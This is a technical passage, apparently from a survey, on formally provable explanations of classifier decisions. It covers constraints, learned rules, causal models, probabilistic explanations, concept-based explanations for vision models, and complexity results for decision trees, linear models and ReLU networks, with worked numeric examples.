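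The constraint x₂ ≤ 4x₁ has a smaller effect. It rules out (0, 4, 3), and if x₃ = 3, the quantity 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ can no longer fall below 5. The abductive explanations are now {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} instead of all three pairs.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) proves that every explanation found without constraints contains one that is valid with them. Constraints rule out some inputs, so a set of features that was enough to guarantee the decision is still enough, and some of its features may become unnecessary. In the paper's example, a company shortlists graduates by the courses they took. One explanation without constraints is "took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic". Since Probability is a prerequisite for Artificial Intelligence, "took Artificial Intelligence but not Logic" is enough.

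Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognize noughts-and-crosses boards on which X has won. One board had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 with the constraint that no square contains both symbols, and 46 with the rule that players take turns.

Some of the extra explanations may reflect the constraints more than the classifier. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) describe a classifier with 𝑛 yes-or-no features that uses only the last one. A constraint makes this feature "yes" exactly when at least ⌊𝑛/2⌋ of the others are "yes". If there are 21 features and all are "yes", any ten of the first 20 form an abductive explanation. This gives 184,756 explanations made up of features the classifier ignores, plus one that consists of the feature it uses.

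Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In this example, only the last feature remains. If a classifier accepts anyone who is a woman or pregnant, the method likewise keeps "woman" and discards "pregnant". Discarding explanations this way makes the computation harder, because the program has to compare explanations as well as prove them.

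Gorji and Rubin decided against this requirement because it can rule out shorter explanations. For one patient in a study of head injuries, an explanation could either give the patient's age group or exclude two other age groups. The first version was shorter, with three conditions instead of four, but the second covered more patients, so neither is better for every purpose.

### Rules learned from data

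Nobody may have written the constraints down, so Yu and colleagues extract them from the training data. Their program looks for if-then rules without exceptions in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". They tested it on 62 versions of 24 public datasets and used the rules to explain three kinds of classifier. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for binarized neural networks, whose weights are +1 or −1:

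| Dataset | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Contrastive explanations grow because some of the easiest ways to change the class are impossible. In one example, a classifier predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". Changing his status to "married" would change the prediction, but under one of the rules, a man who is not in a family is separated. The explanation must therefore include both status and relationship.

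The rules also raise the measured accuracy of methods that rely on sampling. Yu and colleagues checked whether the features these methods select meet the formal definition of an explanation. With the rules applied to the binarized networks, the share of correct explanations rose from 59 to 95 percent for SHAP, from 7 to 70 percent for Anchors and from 8 to 48 percent for LIME. Many of the apparent errors had depended on inputs that the rules exclude.

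All these results assume that the rules are true. The program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, and the average rule held for about 99 percent of test inputs. If each of 2,000 rules fails on 1 percent of new inputs, the average new input violates 20 of them. A wrong rule can also make an explanation badly misleading. Suppose that x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ holds throughout the training data of the worked example, but a new input, (1, 4, 1), violates it. According to the empty explanation, every input is in class 1, but this one is in class 2.

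An individual explanation usually depends on far fewer rules. Yu and colleagues find these rules by removing one at a time and checking whether the explanation still guarantees the class. A subject expert can then judge the remaining rules.

A more radical approach is to treat the dataset as if it contained every possible input. Explanations then come from comparing inputs with the rows of the dataset, without using a solver or inspecting the classifier. But Cooper and Amgoud show that such explanations can contradict each other. Suppose a classifier calls a mouse a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations can fit a dataset that has no platypus, but they conflict for a platypus, which feeds its young milk and lays eggs.

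### When changing one feature changes others

Constraints describe which inputs are possible, but not how changing one feature affects the others. For example, a borrower who cuts expenses may also improve their cashflow. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) adds a causal model, in which equations determine each feature from other features and background factors. A set of features is a cause of the decision if changing them changes the class while some other features keep their actual values and the rest follow the equations. The set must also be minimal.

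In their example, an applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. The network's risk score is 0.66, and 0.5 or more counts as high risk. Removing the high expenses lowers the score to 0.41. Removing the negative cashflow is enough only if the exposure keeps its actual value. Otherwise, the equations give this applicant an unsecured exposure and the risk stays high. Both features are causes, but negative cashflow depends on this condition.

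Strobel and colleagues also tested a network that selects households receiving US food assistance for a review of possible benefit errors. When they ignored the dependencies between features, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 percent of the reported causes were wrong according to their causal model, which they built from the programme's regulations and assumed to be correct. The method handles only yes-or-no features. In tests with artificial data, it finished every case with up to 28 features within three minutes.

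### Accepting a small probability of another class

The other response keeps the whole feature space but weakens the guarantee. Given a distribution over the inputs, a set X of features is enough at level δ if

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) ≥ δ.

*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) calls this probability the precision of the set. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) treats ordinary abductive explanations as the case δ = 1. With real-valued features, even δ = 1 allows exceptions if their total probability is zero.

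For the input (1, 1, 3), with all points of the cube equally likely, the probabilities are:

| Fixed features | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.911 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.844 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.983 |
| x₃ = 3 | 0.999 |
| any two | 1 |

At δ = 0.99, {x₃} is enough, so this explanation needs one feature instead of two. At δ = 0.9, the empty set is enough, but {x₁} is not, even though it fixes one more feature.

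This can't happen with ordinary abductive explanations, where fixing another feature only removes possible counterexamples. Here it also removes inputs of the right class, so the proportion of inputs in that class can rise or fall. The probability of class 1 is 0.6 if x₁ = 0, and 1 if x₁ is 8/3 or more. The average over all values of x₁ is 0.911, and x₁ = 1 is one of the less favourable values.

Without monotonicity, the deletion algorithm can fail, because it assumes that a feature it could not free earlier can never be freed later. For the input (1.3, 1, 1.4) and δ = 0.9, suppose the algorithm frees x₂ first. The remaining set {x₁, x₃} has a probability of 0.925. Freeing either feature lowers the probability to about 0.895, which is below δ, so the algorithm keeps both. Freeing both would give 0.911, which is above δ. The algorithm therefore returns two features when none is needed, and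 repeating the tests would not help. To be sure that a set is minimal, a program may have to check all of the set's subsets, not just those with one feature fewer.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) restores monotonicity by instead limiting the probability that an input both matches the fixed features and has another class. Fixing more features can never raise this probability. But a set of features can pass because few inputs match it. With a limit of 0.03 and equally likely yes-or-no features, any six fixed features pass, because only 1/64 of inputs match them, even if all of those inputs have another class. With real-valued features and a uniform distribution, any single fixed feature passes. The new condition is easier to compute with, but it no longer limits how often the explanation is wrong about the inputs it covers.

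Precision is also monotone when averaged over all decisions. Bassan and colleagues define a global version in which the features in X take their values from a random input, and the average precision must be at least δ. In the worked example, the average is 0.838 with nothing fixed and 0.865 with x₁ fixed. Knowing x₁ makes the class easier to predict on average, although it makes the prediction for (1, 1, 3) less certain.

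### The choice of distribution

A probability of 0.999 for x₃ = 3 means little unless the distribution used to calculate it resembles that of the inputs the network will receive. If half of the real inputs with x₃ = 3 were among the few exceptions, the probability of class 1 would be only 0.5. If instead all real inputs satisfied x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, the probability would be 1 without fixing any feature. A known constraint therefore gives partial knowledge of the distribution, because it identifies inputs with probability zero but does not specify how common the others are.

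Bassan and colleagues distinguish between distributions with independent features, empirical distributions and general ones. Independence is convenient but has the same weakness as the full feature space, because it gives a positive probability to impossible inputs, such as pregnant men. An empirical distribution uses the rows of a dataset, so it preserves the dependencies between features, but it can leave too few rows to compare. If (1, 1, 3) is the only row with x₁ exactly equal to 1, then {x₁} gets a probability of 1 from that row alone. Grouping similar values would help, but the result would then depend on how they are grouped.

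An ordinary abductive explanation does not require choosing a distribution, because its guarantee holds for every input in the feature space and therefore under every distribution on that space. This is a good reason to keep the strict definition when future inputs are unknown or when someone may choose them to cause harm.

### Do these explanations help people?

Bassan and colleagues cite three studies from 2018 and 2022 as evidence that explanations in the form of conditions improve people's predictions more than importance scores do. One of the three introduced Anchors, a sampling method, so it supports using short sufficient conditions but not the need to prove them. An experiment to measure the value of proof would have to compare proved and unproved conditions of the same form and length.

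Papers on formal explanations often use an explanation's length to measure how easy it is to understand. Yu and colleagues, for instance, define interpretability as conciseness. But a short explanation may be harder to use if it relies on a constraint that the reader doesn't know. A graduate who reads "took Artificial Intelligence but not Logic" could conclude that Probability doesn't matter, when the constraint already implies that they took it. Listing the constraints used would prevent this misunderstanding, but it would also add back some of the length they saved.

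The right level of detail also depends on the task. Kolárik and colleagues give the example of scientists who check whether a formula agrees with what they know about their field. These scientists need conditions they can recognize, but this matters less if only another program will use the explanation.

### Concepts instead of pixels

For images, even a short list of pixels explains little, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. One alternative is to state the conditions on a network's internal representation. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) does this for networks that classify images by comparing them with learned examples. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses named concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest".

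One approach splits a classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a class. It finds a direction for each concept using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. This involves averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention the concept, and learning linear maps between CLIP's space and the classifier's. An erasure procedure can then remove a concept from an image's vector.

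A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the class no matter which other concepts the procedure erases. For one group of ship images, {harbour} is such an explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that can be erased to change the class.

With a vocabulary of 200 concepts, checking {harbour} directly would take 2¹⁹⁹ erasures. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic: restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. It is then enough to check the case where everything except "harbour" is erased. If the assumption is false, this check can miss a counterexample. For example, the head might predict "ship" from "harbour" alone but another class from "harbour" and "forest" together. Canizales and colleagues report experimental support for the assumption but do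 not prove it for each network.

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only altered versions of one image's vector, not all images that show a harbour, which is much narrower than the word "abductive" suggests. It also depends on the vocabulary, the concept directions, the linear maps and the erasure procedure, which may also change other concepts. For VGG19 networks, the erasure procedure SpLiCE often changed the prediction before erasing anything, so Canizales and colleagues did not use it there.

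The procedure also affects how many explanations the search finds. For correctly classified cars, the same search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image with one procedure and 92 with another. With a third, it found none within the time limit.

Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers on everyday photographs and satellite images. They examined groups of images, such as all correctly classified cats or all lakes mistaken for pasture. In most groups, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones.

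Some frequent explanations were strange. "Fairy" and "coal" each explained images of annual crops, and "boat, sausage, wreck and sea" explained ships. In both cases CLIP itself was the classifier, so a poor map between two models is probably not the cause. The classifier may rely on irrelevant cues, or the direction labelled "sausage" may represent something else. To estimate how many explanations were plausible, Canizales and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which concepts were relevant to each group. Its answers depend only on the concepts' names, so they cannot show whether the directions match those names.

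## How hard are explanations to find for one decision and for the whole model?

In the experiments above, proving an explanation for a single image took from seconds to hours. Better algorithms have shortened these times, but complexity theory sets limits on how much they can help. It describes how the worst-case time to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, even for the best possible algorithm. Most of the complexity results assume yes-or-no features and two classes. They concern sufficient reasons, which need not be minimal in these papers and are therefore the same as "weak abductive explanations".

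### Complexity classes and quantifiers

The results use five classes of problems:

- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **coNP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a proof.
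- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer checking the proof could also solve any NP problem in one step.
- **NP^PP** has the same definition as Σ₂ᵖ, except that the one-step problems are majority problems, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers generally believe that the classes P, NP, Σ₂ᵖ and NP^PP contain successively harder problems.

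The quantifiers in a definition often show where a problem belongs. The definition of a sufficient reason starts with "for all", so one counterexample proves that a set is not sufficient. Checking a set is therefore in coNP, and a verifier can do it with a single query. For an input v with class c, the problem of whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists has two kinds of quantifier:

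there is an S with at most k features such that, for all z: κ(v on S, z elsewhere) = c.

The feature set S alone is no longer a short proof of "yes", because every input z that agrees with the original input on S must still be checked. The problem is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard assumptions, no method could find a smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time for every network, even if verifier queries were instant. A subset-minimal sufficient reason, from which no feature can be removed, can be found with only one query per feature.

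Contrastive explanations are easier to find because their definition requires only that some S and some z exist. A solver can search for both at once, and a solution is easy to check, so the problem is in NP.

### Results for single decisions

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that these classes are exact for ReLU networks and compared them with simpler models:

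| Problem | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | P | P | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs of a class when some features are fixed | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, although it is easy to check whether a given set of features is sufficient. A program checks that, for each leaf that predicts another class, at least one fixed feature contradicts the path to that leaf. A smallest sufficient reason is therefore a smallest hitting set for these contradictions, and Barceló and colleagues show that trees can encode hard cases of the hitting set problem. In a linear model, a program can find a smallest sufficient reason by fixing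 the features with the largest effects first, as in the additive models discussed earlier.

Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if finding explanations is computationally easier for it. By this measure, trees and linear models are both more interpretable than neural networks, but neither is consistently more interpretable than the other. Barceló and colleagues also show, under an assumption from complexity theory, that finding the smallest input change that alters the class is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with six. The measure doesn't consider whether a person can understand the explanations. A linear model with 10,000 features has explanations that are quick to compute but impossible to take in, and the researchers say that theirs is not the definitive notion of interpretability.

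Ruling out discrimination in a single decision requires knowing whether a feature such as gender appears in *any* minimal explanation. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) places this problem in P for decision trees and in Σ₂ᵖ for neural networks. The hardness result in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) is for a more general kind of decision diagram, in which several paths can share a node, although the paper describes the problem as hard for decision trees too. A yes-or-no feature appears in *every* explanation exactly when flipping it alone changes the class, so checking this is easy for all these models and takes one run with the feature flipped.

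### Allowing exceptions makes the search harder

Probabilistic explanations are harder to find, even though they give a weaker guarantee. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. If the class must stay the same with probability at least δ, where 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether some set of at most k features is enough is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching through sets of features, and the PP part from computing the probability for each set. Because a single counterexample no longer refutes a set, a program has to count the inputs that keep the class.

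Sampling removes most of the difficulty of counting. If a program only has to distinguish feature sets that reach δ from those that fall at least 0.05 short, about 880 random inputs are enough to test one set with an error rate of at most one third, and repeating the test lowers that rate. Searching for a small set remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Listing all d features is always within a factor of d, so no such algorithm can guarantee a result much better than that.

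For decision trees, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* showed that the problem is only in NP and conjectured that it is NP-hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proved that finding even a subset-minimal set is NP-hard. The deletion algorithm finds such a set in polynomial time when no exceptions are allowed, but it can fail when they are, as the previous section showed.

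### Reasons that hold for every input

A global sufficient reason is a set S of features that is a sufficient reason for every input:

for all x and z: κ(x on S, z elsewhere) = κ(x).

In other words, the features in S always determine the class. For the dolphin classifier, gills, teeth and length form such a set because the beak never affects the class.

The worked example needs all three features, because changing any one of them can change the class. The input (0, 2, 1) is in class 2, since 6x₁ + 5x₃ is 5 and 4x₂ is 8. Raising x₁ to 1 makes the comparison 11 against 8, lowering x₂ to 1 makes it 5 against 4, and raising x₃ to 2 makes it 10 against 8. Each of these changes alone gives class 1.

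Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that every classifier has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient reason. It consists of every feature that can change the class on its own for at least one input. To see why these features are enough, suppose that changing several features outside this set together could change the class. If we changed them one at a time, the class would change at some step. The feature changed at that step would then belong to the set, which is a contradiction.

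Because the minimal set is unique, the deletion algorithm finds it in any order, and it is also the smallest. This reverses some of the results for single decisions:

| Model | Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | Smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | P |
| Linear models | P | coNP-complete |
| ReLU networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For a network, one verification query per feature is enough to determine whether changing that feature alone can change a decision. Each query uses two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in that feature, and the verifier searches for a case where the copies predict different classes. This could be useful for checking fairness, for example by proving that changing gender alone never changes a decision. But each query covers the whole feature space, which makes it much harder for current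 verifiers than the queries in their benchmarks, which cover only small neighbourhoods.

The linear models in the table are hard because a feature with a small weight may never matter, and checking whether it does can be difficult. Suppose four yes-or-no features have weights 6, 10, 14 and 1, and the class is 1 when the total is at least 17. The last feature matters, because 6 + 10 = 16 and adding 1 reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 19, it would matter only if some of the other weights added up to 18, and none do. With many weights, checking whether some of them add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. If the features are real numbers, the difficulty disappears, because every feature with a non-zero weight matters as long as the boundary passes through the interior of the feature space.

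The same argument shows why the strict definition tends to include nearly every feature of a ReLU network. On each flat piece of the decision boundary, slightly changing a feature moves an input across the boundary unless that feature's coefficient is exactly zero there. Training rarely makes a feature's coefficient zero on every piece, so even a feature that matters for one input in a billion usually ends up in the set.

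A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the class of every input:

for all x, there is a z such that κ(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ κ(x).

For the dolphin classifier, {gills, teeth} is such a reason. Adding gills turns any dolphin into a non-dolphin, and removing any gills and setting teeth to many turns any non-dolphin into a dolphin. {gills, length} also works, so these reasons need not be unique. The worked example again needs all three features, because an input with x₁ = 4, x₂ = 0 or x₃ = 4 stays in class 1 however the other two features change.

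### Three properties of the global average

The global version of probabilistic explanations from the previous section replaces "for every input" with an average over inputs. This average, called the value of a set S, is the probability that two random inputs agreeing on S have the same class. A global δ-sufficient reason is a set with a value of at least δ.

The results of Bassan, Huang and Katz depend on three properties:

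- A value is **monotone** if fixing another feature never lowers it.
- It is **supermodular** if the gain from fixing a feature never shrinks as the set of features already fixed grows.
- It is **submodular** if this gain never grows.

The table shows the effect of fixing x₁ on the global value and on the probability of class 1 for the single input (1, 1, 3), with all points of the cube equally likely:

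| Already fixed | Global value | Gain | Probability at (1, 1, 3) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.838 → 0.865 | 0.027 | 0.911 → 0.844 | −0.067 |
| x₂ | 0.851 → 0.893 | 0.043 | 0.983 → 1 | 0.017 |
| x₃ | 0.858 → 0.911 | 0.053 | 0.999 → 1 | 0.001 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.881 → 1 | 0.119 | 1 → 1 | 0 |

The global gains are all positive and grow as more features are fixed, as monotonicity and supermodularity require. At (1, 1, 3), the gain is negative, then positive, then zero, so the probability for this single decision has none of the three properties.

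The global value is monotone because fixing a feature splits a group of inputs into subgroups, and the subgroups are on average at least as uniform as the whole. Suppose that 70 percent of a group is in class 1. Two random members then have the same class with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If a yes-or-no feature splits the group into halves with 90 and 50 percent in class 1, the probabilities in the halves are 0.82 and 0.50, which average 0.66. This average cannot fall under any distribution of inputs, although the probability of keeping the class can fall for an individual input. For a class 1 input in the second half, it falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

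Supermodularity requires independent features. Bassan, Huang and Katz give an example in which the class equals x₁, and x₂ is correlated with x₁. Fixing x₂ first raises the value from 0.52 to 0.60, because x₂ contains information about x₁, but fixing it after x₁ adds nothing.

For contrastive reasons, the value of S is the probability that two random inputs that agree *outside* S have different classes. It equals 1 minus the sufficient value of the features outside S, so it is also monotone, and it is submodular if the features are independent. In the worked example, freeing x₁ adds 0.119 if it is freed first but only 0.027 if it is freed last. With two classes, the value is at most 1/2, even if every feature is free. Its maximum in the worked example is 0.162, so no set of features is a global contrastive reason at δ = 0.2.

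### Greedy search on a fixed dataset

Monotonicity makes the deletion algorithm work again. In the worked example with δ = 0.9, the algorithm can free x₂, which leaves a value of 0.911. Freeing another feature would leave at most 0.865, so the algorithm stops at {x₁, x₃}. By monotonicity, no proper subset of this set can meet the threshold. At δ = 0.88, all three pairs are minimal, and in general there can be exponentially many minimal sets.

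For a decision tree with independent features, a program can compute the value exactly by comparing pairs of leaves. For any other model, Bassan, Huang and Katz use a fixed dataset as the distribution. The program runs the model once on each row, finds the pairs of rows that agree on S, and counts how many of these pairs the model puts in the same class. This takes polynomial time for any network and needs no verifier.

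For a single decision, they prove that finding a subset-minimal set is NP-hard even if the dataset contains only one row. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or all features are 1. The input is all ones, and the single data row is all zeros. Fixing a set of features then means setting them to 1 and all others to 0. For the formula "not x₁, and either x₁ or x₂", fixing only x₂ gives (0, 1), which makes the formula true, so {x₂} is enough. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the full set of features is enough, so an explanation with fewer features would show that the formula is satisfiable.

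A smallest global set is harder to find than a subset-minimal one, but submodularity helps a greedy method approximate it. The method starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one with the largest gain. For contrastive reasons with independent features, a classic theorem limits how far the result can exceed the smallest possible size. The limit is proportional to the logarithm of the value of all features together divided by the smallest value of any single feature. On a dataset D, this logarithm is at most 2 ln|D|. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that without independence, no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better than ln|D|, under a standard assumption. For one decision, no bounded guarantee is possible for contrastive reasons, because it is NP-hard even to tell whether such a reason exists.

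The bound is informative only in its original form, as a ratio of values, and not in terms of |D|. If n features all vary and are independent within a dataset, every combination of their values must occur, so the dataset has at least 2ⁿ rows and 2 ln|D| is at least about 1.39n. Simply listing all n features gives a tighter bound, since that is at most n times as many as necessary.

For sufficient reasons, the bound has an extra term that compares a feature's gain when added last with its gain when added first. The proof relies on the claim that a feature with no gain at the start is redundant, which is false for "exclusive or". With two random yes-or-no features, knowing either one leaves the value at 1/2, while knowing both raises it to 1. A greedy search that starts with no features would choose any feature with a tiny effect before either of these two. For a single decision, the limit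 proved by Wäldchen and colleagues is more accurate than Bassan, Huang and Katz's further statement that no bounded approximation exists. That statement cannot be literally true of sufficient reasons, since all n features together always form one.

### What an average over a dataset guarantees

The global value is an average, so it can be high even if the fixed features are misleading for some inputs. In the worked example, {x₁, x₃} has a value of 0.911 and passes at δ = 0.9. But the input (0, 4, 3) is in class 2, and only 6 percent of inputs with x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 3 are in that class. The value of 0.911 is also no higher than the accuracy of guessing class 1 for every input.

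The global value can also mislead because few rows of a dataset may agree on the fixed features. In a dataset of 1,000 random points from the cube, {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃} would almost certainly each have a value of exactly 1. The algorithm would then return a single feature for any network, although the worked example needs three. With yes-or-no features, the problem appears once more features are fixed, since about 20 random ones are enough to tell almost all of 1,000 rows apart.

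The contrast between global and local explanations is also partly due to different ways of letting features vary. The polynomial-time algorithm compares whole rows, while the hardness proofs for single decisions combine values from the input with values from a data row, which can create inputs that are not in the dataset. If the global value combined rows in this way, it would no longer be monotone. For example, if the dataset consists of the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the network computes "exclusive or", both rows are in class 0, so the value with nothing fixed is 1. Fixing x₁ and taking x₂ from a random row gives (0, 1) or (1, 0) half the time, so the value falls to 1/2. The contrast for decision trees does not depend on this difference, because the two ways are equivalent when features are independent.

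### Worst-case hardness in practice

A hardness result means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every network, but trained networks may not be among the hard cases. The proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas or graphs, and verifiers solve many large instances from the competition described earlier. Arenas and colleagues computed smallest sufficient reasons for decision trees trained to recognize the digit 1 in MNIST images, although this problem is also NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues call the focus on the worst case a limitation of their approach and suggest looking for model properties that better predict the difficulty.

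The model's structure is one such property. For the neural additive models described earlier, the number of queries that Bassan, Elboher and colleagues run on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The size of the neighbourhood also matters because most ReLUs keep the same state when the features can change only slightly, leaving few cases to check.

The results are still a good guide to which guarantees a tool can offer. A program designed to find the smallest explanation for any network must sometimes take extremely long or fail to find it. It is more realistic to guarantee a subset-minimal explanation that holds without exceptions.
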